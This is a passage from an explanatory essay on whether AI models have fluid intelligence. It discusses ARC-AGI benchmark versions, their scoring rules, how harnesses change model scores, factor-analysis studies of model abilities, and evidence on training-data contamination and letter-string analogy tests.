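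Frieder concludes that no single component explains the results. The system also depended on compressing the model to fit the permitted hardware, and one submission for each test used a model trained further on the agents' recorded work. So the scores don't measure how much the loop contributes without a capable model inside it.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, offer a more direct comparison. Their harness (the software around a model that passes it the test and carries out its actions) has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games alone and 95.35% with the harness. The second score is somewhat inflated because the researchers gave games that scored below 80 another run at a higher setting and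 kept the better result, though this could hardly explain most of the 82-point gap.

Before an agent can write such a program, it has to decide which cells form an object and which properties matter. Carpenter and colleagues found that students had the same difficulty and often failed Raven's problems because they grouped the parts wrongly.

Agents also have to decide what to keep. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, Wu (2026) studied the files one agent wrote. When it moved to a new level, the agent abandoned 74% of its earlier scripts and rewrote them, keeping the general rules and leaving out the details of the old level. In one case it replaced a fixed number with a value it had to supply for each task. But it never corrected its written notes, and had to resolve the contradictions in them by checking a complete log of the game.

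Vahdati and colleagues had argued in March 2026 that machines have a fundamental difficulty with combining rules, because scores in every family of methods fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Scores for the small networks fell about five- or sixfold. Frieder's score of 87.22 makes it hard to maintain that the difficulty is fundamental to all these methods, though it may still be serious for networks that learn from the puzzles alone.

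### Where the preferences come from

Suppose the new input in the invented task also had a green cell. "Blue becomes red" and "every colored cell becomes red" both fit the two examples, but the first rule leaves the cell green and the second turns it red. The examples can't decide between them, so each method has to get its answer from somewhere else:

| Method | What decides the color of the green cell |
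|---|---|
| Program search | The operations that the designer supplied, and the order in which the search tries them |
| AlexNot | Which rule is shorter in the language that its designers wrote |
| Language models, with or without a loop | What the model learned from its training data |
| Test-time training | Mostly earlier training, since no version of the examples has a third color |
| Tiny Recursive Model | How colors behave in the other puzzles it trained on |
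| CompressARC | The structure of the network |

CompressARC's only data is the puzzle itself, but its designers still gave it a preference for some rules over others. They built the network to treat all directions and colors alike at the start, which makes some rules much shorter to describe than others. Goodman's argument about "grue" implies that no method can avoid having such a preference.

Preferences from a designer are easy to use and inspect. If AlexNot gets a task wrong, a person can read the program it chose and see why. But the designer has to foresee which concepts the puzzles will need, and the designer's choices can hinder a capable model. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the makers of The Duck, a coding agent that won an early prize on ARC-AGI-3, found that hand-made tools hurt its performance and that it did better when the model improvised its own.

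Preferences learned from training data apply to far more problems, but they make it harder to tell how much a system worked out for itself. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) attribute most of the recent progress on that test to heavy computation with leading models and to training aimed at the benchmark itself. Both approaches draw on a great deal of earlier learning. That learning helps especially with puzzles that people design, because a model trained on human writing is likely to prefer the rules that people find natural.

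## How well do machines do on rule-discovery tests?

François Chollet designed ARC-AGI around the definition of intelligence in his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence". He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, which is different from skill itself. Suppose two programs learn a new board game well enough to beat a good club player. The first practiced for 50 games. The second practiced for 10 million, and its programmers had given it a list of strong openings. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the first program is much more intelligent, because it needed much less practice and no list of openings.

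The definition uses three quantities. Priors are whatever a system has before it meets the task, such as the list of openings. Experience is the information it gets while practicing. Generalization difficulty is how far the final test departs from the situations the system practiced on. Leaving out some weights, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

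For example, if a task had a difficulty of 0.6, a system with priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.1 would score 2, while one with the same priors and experience of 1 would score only 0.5. Chollet defines all three quantities in terms of the lengths of the shortest programs that solve a task, an idea closely related to minimum description length. No method can find the shortest program for every task, so nobody can calculate the formula exactly.

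To solve this, Chollet designed a test that tries to hold priors and experience constant instead of measuring them. The tasks rely only on what young children know, so people and machines should need the same few priors. The small number of examples limits experience. The tasks used for official scores are kept secret, so developers can't build the answers into their systems.

Still, a language model has trained on far more text than any child could read, and the test can't remove that advantage. Chollet's formula would lower the model's score to account for this training, but ARC-AGI scores aren't adjusted for it.

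### What each version added

| Version | Release | What the solver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find the rule that changes one grid into another |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Do the same when several rules combine or depend on each other |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Find out by playing how an unfamiliar game works and how to win it |

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper on the third version of the test. Some ARC-AGI-2 tasks also use symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. For instance, the number of holes in a shape might determine its color.

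In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to produce the examples, which the first two versions supplied at the start. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and the player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move, or select a cell. The player gets no instructions or stated goal. In an invented example, a player might press a key and see a small square move up, then notice that crossing a striped cell rotates a shape in the corner. The player would have to guess, or discover by accident, that the level ends when that shape matches another one. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

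The designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". They also used program length to check that each game was new. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. To rule out luck, the designers generally rejected levels that random play could win more than once in 10,000 tries, except for easy opening levels.

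There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, which are harder and deliberately different. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. The designers reversed the balance because they suspected that leading models had trained on huge numbers of tasks like the public ones. Of the hidden games, 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models, whose developers could in principle see the games when the models play them. The other 55 are for the competition.

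### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put human performance at 100% and leading AI models' at 0.26%. But the tests with people don't show that an ordinary person can win every game.

For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tested more than 400 people without training. Willison (2025) quotes its president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. For ARC-AGI-3, ten members of the public tried each game at a test center in San Francisco. A game qualified if at least two of them completed every level, so a game that eight people failed could still count as fully solvable by humans. Six or more people completed many of the games.

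The testers were about 500 ordinary people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organization did not select them for skill at puzzles, and it paid them $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from their game records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a low human figure because it was defending its own model's low score. But one would expect a figure well below 100% given how ARC Prize chose the games and calculates the score.

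### Counting actions

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes as well as on how many levels it completes. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes a person near the middle (the third best of five, for example) as the baseline. If that person took h actions and the AI took a, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

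An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for slow play on the others.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it took twice as many actions on those levels, it would score 10%. The score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

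This makes very low scores hard to interpret. An agent that completed only the first level of every five-level game, using four times as many actions as the baseline, would score about 0.4%. The best models scored roughly the same in spring 2026, so their scores alone don't show that they had learned nothing.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical human. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But a stopped agent also can't reach the later levels, which carry the most weight, so the effect could be larger for agents that start slowly.

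### The course of the scores

Machines took longest to do well on ARC-AGI-1. In the first competition, in 2020, 913 teams took part, and the winner used program search to solve about 20% of the hidden tasks. Making language models bigger hardly helped. In the 2024 competition, test-time training reached 53.5%. OpenAI's language models o1 and o3 also made progress that year by reasoning at length before they answered.

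When ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, non-reasoning language models scored 0% on it and reasoning systems scored below 10%. By December 2025, the best commercial model had reached 37.6%, according to ARC Prize. Six months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-3 seemed much harder at first. Claude Opus 4.6 led at the launch on 25 March 2026 with 0.50%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. Newer models did no better at the start of May, when ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave their scores as 0.43% and 0.18%. Less than six months after the launch, GPT-6 had almost a perfect score. These are some of the later scores in ARC Prize's *Results*:

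| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
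| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The first version no longer separates the leading models. Ten entries in the full list, from three companies, score exactly 98.5%. So many different models probably stop at the same score because something is wrong with the remaining tasks, such as examples that fit more than one reasonable rule.

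The third version still separates the other models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, made by the company Thinking Machines, score nearly the same on the two grid tests, but one scores 72% on the games and the other less than 3%. Finding a rule from given examples is evidently not enough to win the games, although the software around the model can also account for part of such a gap.

### Why the harness matters so much

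GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and found that ARC Prize's harness was making it forget.

The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and the short visible replies, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn without the plan behind its last move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. People take about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the harness could drop the beginning of a level before a model reached the end.

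OpenAI changed two settings so that the model's private reasoning was kept from turn to turn and old material was summarized, which is called compaction, instead of deleted. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI already used both in its own products.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The comparison is doubtful because OpenAI used the easier public games, while the 30.2% appears to come from the hidden ones. Chollet's reply, which the article reports, is more useful. He ruled out any harness that was made for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that every customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. He conceded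 that allowing these settings could make it harder to compare companies on equal terms.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness also uses the company's own features for keeping private reasoning and summarizing long histories. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored as follows on the semi-private games:

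| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of private reasoning hardly matters with the adapter, but it matters a great deal with the Standard harness, where none works better than a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. A model that reasons briefly in private may write less in the reply and so lose more of its thinking.

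The harness even changes which company is ahead. Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with an adapter but 49.8% without, and GPT-6.2 Astra drops from 100% to 70.3%. On the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%. (ARC Prize's list of results doesn't give the harness for each score, but the ARC-AGI-3 scores of GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match the runs with an adapter.)

ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness, which also allows a direct comparison between models. The adapter result seems a fairer measure of whether a model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the people who set the baseline, though they had no scratch pad, could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier.

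A harness built for the games themselves can greatly raise a model's score on one game and not help on another. ARC Prize had researchers develop such harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the same model scored 0% with or without it. The model could therefore read the screen and play well with a suitable strategy, but such a strategy may not carry over to other games. ARC Prize also released a harness that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves, to show that a public score can mean little.

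More general agent systems can have equally large effects. NVIDIA (2026) reported on 21 August that its system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Twelve days later, GPT-6 scored close to 100% with only its provider's ordinary features.

### Fewer actions than people

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to remain less efficient than people, and thought that even an AI that won a game would probably need far more exploration. But GPT-6 Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level.

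The comparison, if anything, favors people, because the median leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. The score counts only actions, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a move without affecting its score, just as a person can think before moving. ARC Prize chose this measure because it shows how much experience of a game the player needed, which is one of the quantities in Chollet's definition.

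People are still far cheaper. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The testers tried about nine games in a session, so ARC Prize paid them around $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

### The 2026 competition

The annual ARC Prize competition sets tighter limits than tests of commercial models do, requiring entries to run offline on modest hardware. Frieder's ARC-AGI-2 entry, for instance, had twelve hours on four graphics processors.

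ARC Prize released this year's results on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 track by scoring 91.25% on the private tasks, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Four teams passed the Grand Prize threshold of 85%, which no entry had reached in 2024 or 2025. The winning entries are open source, so a high score on ARC-AGI-2 no longer requires a leading company's model.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but no one has claimed the track's $700,000 Grand Prize. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first prize for a paper on a method that gives a model a complete record of its observations and actions, which it can search with code. This is another way to deal with the forgetting that held back GPT-5.6 Sol.

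ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and a definite way to win, while ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to require new ideas. Matrix tests mostly don't require new ideas either, since their rules are of familiar kinds.

### Matrices in words and in pictures

A person playing an ARC-AGI-3 game sees colored shapes, while the models in OpenAI's tests received each screen as text. With Raven-type matrices, using text instead of images can determine what the test measures. A description such as "two triangles" already identifies the objects and separates their shape from their number. People often fail Raven's problems because they group the parts wrongly, so a description that groups them correctly removes much of the difficulty.

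In earlier studies, models did much better with text than with pictures. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu turned matrix problems into grids of digits and gave them to GPT-3, which did as well as university students or better on most types. In 2024, Yizhe Zhang and colleagues at Apple gave matrix problems as pictures to several models, including GPT-4V, and found that they often did little better than guessing. The two studies used different problems and different models, so the difference in results doesn't reliably measure how much harder it is for models to work from pictures.

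Both studies are also too old to show what models can do in late 2026. Models that solve over 90% of ARC-AGI-2 would probably find most matrices easy in text form, since matrices use only a few types of rule and the answer is always among the options. Their ARC-AGI scores are much weaker evidence about matrices in pictures, where a model first has to see which parts belong together.

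## Do AI systems have separate fluid and crystallized abilities?

People often compare a language model's weights to crystallized ability and its processing of the current input to fluid ability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou similarly call the knowledge a model gains in training crystallized, and argue that abstract logic problems require fluid intelligence because they have no subject matter to remember.

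One of their examples is the problem of coloring a network of points joined by lines, using only red and blue, so that no line joins two points of the same color. A model that has learned the relevant theorem only has to look for a closed loop with an odd number of lines, since the coloring is impossible exactly when such a loop exists. Without the theorem, a model has to try out colorings. As with Horn's shoe problem, the answer alone doesn't show which method the model used.

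Arkoudas and Batzoglou also note that o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 99.5% on a difficult American mathematics exam but usually ranked in the bottom half of 24 models on their tests of formal proof. This could be because the exam rewards remembered methods. But formal proofs also require rules of inference, which models learn in training, so abstract problems reduce the role of crystallized ability without removing it.

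### Weights and input

The comparison works well in simple cases. Suppose a user tells a model that a *dax* is a cup with two handles and asks whether an ordinary mug is a dax. The model can answer, but its weights don't change, so it can't use the definition in the next conversation unless the software saves it. It can still use words it learned in training, such as *frugal*.

However, the ability to learn from the input is stored in the weights. Before training, the weights are random, and a model that reads the definition of *dax* produces gibberish. Training on text builds this ability because in many passages an early part, such as a definition or a list of examples, helps to predict a later part.

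The reasoning a model writes out also draws on stored knowledge. A model that solves a grid puzzle by trying a half turn and then a left-right flip learned both ideas in training. Similarly, the students who solved Raven's problems already knew most of the kinds of rule in them.

Not all work on the input is fluid. If a user pastes in a manual and asks how long the warranty lasts, the model only has to find the right sentence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that developers use very long inputs to make up for models' inability to store new memories. They consider this inefficient and doubt it can work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated information.

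Having information in the input is different from holding it in working memory. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) had models search boxes for hidden tokens, with every earlier move still in the input. People who played without a record of their moves mostly lost points by forgetting. Some models did badly even with the full record, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the pictures came with text that added no new information.

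The comparison between weights and crystallized ability fails for systems that train at test time. CompressARC, for example, starts with random weights and stores in them everything it learns about a single puzzle. If everything in the weights is crystallized, CompressARC has no fluid ability, yet it solves puzzles for which it had no learned solution. It makes more sense to ask what a system had already learned when it was given the problem, regardless of where it stores new learning.

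### Knowledge before reasoning

In Cattell's investment theory, children use fluid ability to build knowledge. Developers of language models usually work in the opposite order. They first train a model to predict text, which gives it a great deal of knowledge, and then train it on problems whose answers a computer can check, which makes it much better at solving new problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, 8 out of 10 points for general knowledge and 0 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems. GPT-5, from 2025, got 9 for knowledge and 7 for reasoning.

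The reversal is less complete than it looks. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are different models, so comparing them is more like comparing two generations than following one child. Models also develop the ability to learn from examples in the input during the first stage of training, while they are acquiring knowledge. And people don't strictly follow Cattell's order, since Kievit and colleagues found that teenagers and young adults with larger vocabularies later gained more in reasoning.

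Whether fluid ability comes before crystallized ability in a model, as it does in Cattell's theory, also depends on what counts as fluid ability. The training procedure finds regularities in unfamiliar text and turns them into lasting skills, so it could be considered the fluid part, and then the order is the same as Cattell's. But tests of fluid intelligence measure what the finished model can do with a new problem, and by that definition the order is reversed. The text the model learns from is also largely a record of what people worked out with their own fluid ability.

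Machines don't have to learn in this order. The Tiny Recursive Model solved many ARC-AGI-1 tasks without ever training on ordinary text.

### Factor studies of models

Researchers can apply factor analysis to AI by treating models as the test-takers. If models have separate fluid and crystallized abilities, and differ in both, tests of reasoning on new problems and tests of knowledge should form two clusters.

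An early study of language models seemed to find something like separate fluid and crystallized abilities. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, language modeling (predicting text) and reasoning. Comprehension and reasoning correlated 0.51. Two tasks designed to measure fluid reasoning loaded 0.74 and 0.88 on the reasoning factor, while a test of factual knowledge loaded 0.82 on comprehension. But another test they had classified as a knowledge test had the highest loading on reasoning.

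A bigger problem with the reasoning factor is that two versions of the same OpenAI model account for 78% of the variation in its scores. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 standard deviations above average, while the next best model scored 1.0. The factor may therefore mostly reflect whatever OpenAI did differently with one model. Burnell and colleagues got similar factors with a second method, but they used the same 29 models, so the second result doesn't resolve this problem.

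Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, left after they removed near-duplicates from 3,862 openly shared ones. They chose 12 tests to measure four of the CHC abilities, including fluid reasoning. Scores on the tests correlated 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people, and they found a strong general factor. The knowledge and reading tests also shared a smaller factor, but they found no separate fluid factor.

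This isn't good evidence that models lack fluid ability. Two of the three "fluid" tests were mathematics tests. The third, HellaSwag, asks which sentence best continues a description, such as one of a woman trying to bathe a dog. Its scores correlated 0.95 with scores on a reading test but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the two mathematics tests, so the three tests probably didn't all measure the same ability. In people, Gf is also so close to g that a factor analysis can fail to separate the two.

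Ilić and Gignac admit that their tests of fluid ability were weak, and they do not decide whether the general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, overstates their conclusion by citing them as favoring achievement and as finding little evidence of fluid intelligence.

Newer studies have also mostly found one dominant factor. They include *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) and *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026).

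| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, together 82% of the variation in scores |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor, 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the variation that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component, 90% |
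| Zhu | 96 | 12 | First component, 79% |

(A first component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Zhu's 96 "models" include the same model at different reasoning settings.)

These studies agree less on the number of smaller factors. Zhu cites a study of 60 models and 44 tests that found eight, using a more lenient rule for keeping factors. Zhu's standard rule kept only one, but in some analyses three factors predicted a model's score on a left-out test slightly better than one did. A single number therefore seems to miss part of what the tests measure, but Zhu's results don't identify that part as fluid ability.

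Krakauer suggests that the general factor has weakened since developers began building reasoning models. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. With so few later models, the drop could easily be chance. Zhu's figure from July 2026 is 79%, so the general factor doesn't seem to have collapsed.

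The best hint of a separate fluid ability comes from matrix puzzles. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven-type matrices as pictures. The scores correlated only 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, but 0.87 with their scores on ARC-AGI-2. This pattern would be very different from the one in people, whose matrix scores are closely related to g. However, the 0.87 correlation comes from six models, and the true value could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.99. Both tests also use visual patterns, so the shared ability might be vision rather than reasoning.

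### Why a factor may not be a part of the model

As with people, a single factor can appear even if every model has two separate abilities. Suppose knowledge and reasoning never affect each other, but both improve with each generation of models. If a model's generation accounts for three quarters of the variation in each, the two will correlate 0.75. Factor analysis would then suggest one general ability, even though the two correlate only because both improved across generations.

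In Zhu's data, release dates accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. But when Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%.

Size could also explain the general factor, since bigger AI models tend to do better at everything. Kearns argues that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, because it split into several factors in a statistical model that accounted for size. But that model also rescaled the scores to stretch out differences near 0% and 100%, and a version that rescaled the scores without accounting for size gave almost the same split. The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and size explains only part of it.

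Factor analysis normally assumes that the people tested are independent of one another, but language models are much less independent. Many are modified copies of the same few originals, and nearly all learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If a widely used collection contains many mathematics problems with solutions, the models trained on it may all improve at mathematics. Developers also work to raise scores on well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicate models, but this solves only part of the problem.

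A pattern in models' scores can look like a separate ability but reflect how one company develops its models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes an analysis of many models' scores in which the first component was roughly general capability. The second, called "Claudiness", was high in models that were strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. The paper itself gives each model a single capability number, which predicts most of that model's scores well.

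Researchers would have to look inside a single model to find out whether it has separate abilities. Kearns suggests interfering with the parts of a network that seem to support a capability. This would be more like Hebb's work with brain-injured patients than Cattell's work with tables of correlations. If switching off part of a model ruined its reasoning about new problems but left its vocabulary intact, that would be much better evidence of two abilities than even a large set of benchmark scores.

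### Scoring machines on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the factors found in people rather than looking for factors among models. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and strength of its mental skills, and they use CHC theory to decide what to test. Kevin McGrew, who put that theory together, is a co-author. The definition covers ten abilities worth 10 points each, and a system that scored all 100 points would count as AGI.

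| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

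GPT-5's overall reasoning score doesn't show that it is weak at discovering rules. The model got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, but only 2 of the 4 points for induction. It also missed the single point for adaptation, which requires finding an unstated sorting rule from feedback.

These scores are more than a year old and no longer show what the best models can do. GPT-6.2, for instance, solves nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 and wins the games in ARC-AGI-3, where the player must also work out unstated rules from feedback.

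The adaptation score was already open to question. Hendrycks and colleagues' example of an adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examiner changes the sorting rule without warning. Haznitrama and colleagues gave a version of it to ten models, including GPT-5. Relative to people, the models did better on it than on matrices or the box search. The two research teams may have used different settings, since Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-5 choose how long to reason. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the AGI definition for not specifying whether performance that depends on prompting is enough, and for requiring breadth across the ten abilities but not success under new conditions.

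The total score depends heavily on how the points are divided. Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics rest largely on earlier learning and are together worth 30 points, of which GPT-5 got 29. Reasoning about new problems is worth 10. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weightings would be reasonable and that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 and still be unable to form lasting memories. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

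Some researchers have grouped ten abilities back into two. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) matches reasoning directly with Gf and general knowledge with Gc, then divides the other eight between them, counting speed as fluid. This grouping suits a simple mathematical model, but factor studies of people, including Horn and Cattell's own data, separate speed from fluid reasoning.

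A more basic objection is that researchers derived the CHC abilities from differences between people, and nobody has shown that machines' abilities fall into the same groups. Most of the factor studies suggest that they don't, although their tests were poorly suited to finding out. The scores can still be useful, because a list of what educated adults can do is a reasonable checklist for a machine that is supposed to match them, even if the machine's abilities are organized differently.

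But a score on the checklist isn't evidence that the machine works the way a person does. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, compare such systems to airplanes, which fly by quite different means from birds. The pattern of errors can partly indicate how alike two systems are. Eight of the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested showed little or no tendency to do badly on the same things as people. The other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched people's pattern of difficulty about as closely as people matched each other's.

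## Does a high test score show that a machine has fluid intelligence?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers want to measure. It can be high for people and low for machines, because psychologists learned what test scores mean by studying people. For example, full marks on a mental arithmetic test would suggest that a person has a good working memory. A pocket calculator would also get full marks, but this wouldn't suggest that it has a good working memory.

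*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) separates performance, what a test-taker does on the test, from competence, the general ability behind it. Anyone who infers fluid intelligence (Gf) from a high ARC-AGI score has to assume that the puzzles were new to the solver, that the solver found the intended rule and not another one that gives the same answer, and that it could use what it found on other problems. Researchers have tested all three assumptions, though mostly on models that newer ones now outperform.

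### Were the puzzles new?

ARC Prize keeps its official tasks secret, so a model can't have memorized the answers. In January 2026, however, Chollet and colleagues reported that secrecy was no longer enough. Their software gives a model each grid as rows of digits, without naming the test or mentioning colors. Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning that the target was "Green (3)" and the pattern "Magenta (6)", which are ARC's color codes. The model almost certainly learned these codes from ARC material in its training data and recognized the puzzles from their format alone.

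Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes its training examples and fails on anything else. Gemini could solve tasks it had never seen, but it had an advantage because the hidden tasks closely resemble the public ones. The researchers could not tell whether developers had deliberately trained their models for the test, or how much this familiarity raised the scores.

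To measure part of the effect, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with ten symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark. They gave GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks twice in each form. The rules stayed the same, but with symbols the average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

Some of that drop may have nothing to do with familiarity, since a model may find rows of punctuation harder to read. But changing the symbols removes only the familiar notation, and a model that has practiced on thousands of flips and color changes keeps that advantage. So the experiment shows that familiarity probably mattered, but not how much of the score would remain without it.

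### The dispute over letter strings

Researchers had been arguing since 2023 about whether letter puzzles like the ones Copycat solved were new to language models. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of letter-string problem. They concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model without training for it. Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected in *Response* (2023) that such puzzles might resemble text in the training data. They tested GPT-3 with an invented alphabet and wider steps between the letters.

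Suppose the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If *xylk* changes to *xylw*, what should *bfzt* change to? The rule replaces the last letter with the next one in this alphabet, so the answer is *bfzn*. The same rule works in the ordinary alphabet, but nobody has seen these strings before.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran larger tests of this kind. They used 28 partly scrambled alphabets and several made of symbols, and they also altered the digit matrices from the 2023 study, either by moving the gap or by replacing the digits with symbols. These are the average scores:

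| Problem | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, all alphabets | 75% | 35% | 45% |
| Digit matrices, gap at the bottom right | 72% | 81% | 81% |
| Digit matrices, gap in a random place | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| Matrices of symbols | 70% | 79% | 79% |

On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did much worse with unfamiliar ones. The models could usually give the next letter in an invented alphabet when asked, so trouble with the instructions doesn't by itself explain their lower scores.

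GPT-4 scored higher than people when the gap in the matrix was at the bottom right, but far lower when the gap was elsewhere, although it could always identify the gap's position in a simple matrix. A person who understands a matrix can fill in any cell, but a gap at the end suits a language model because the model predicts the next piece of text, and the answer comes next.

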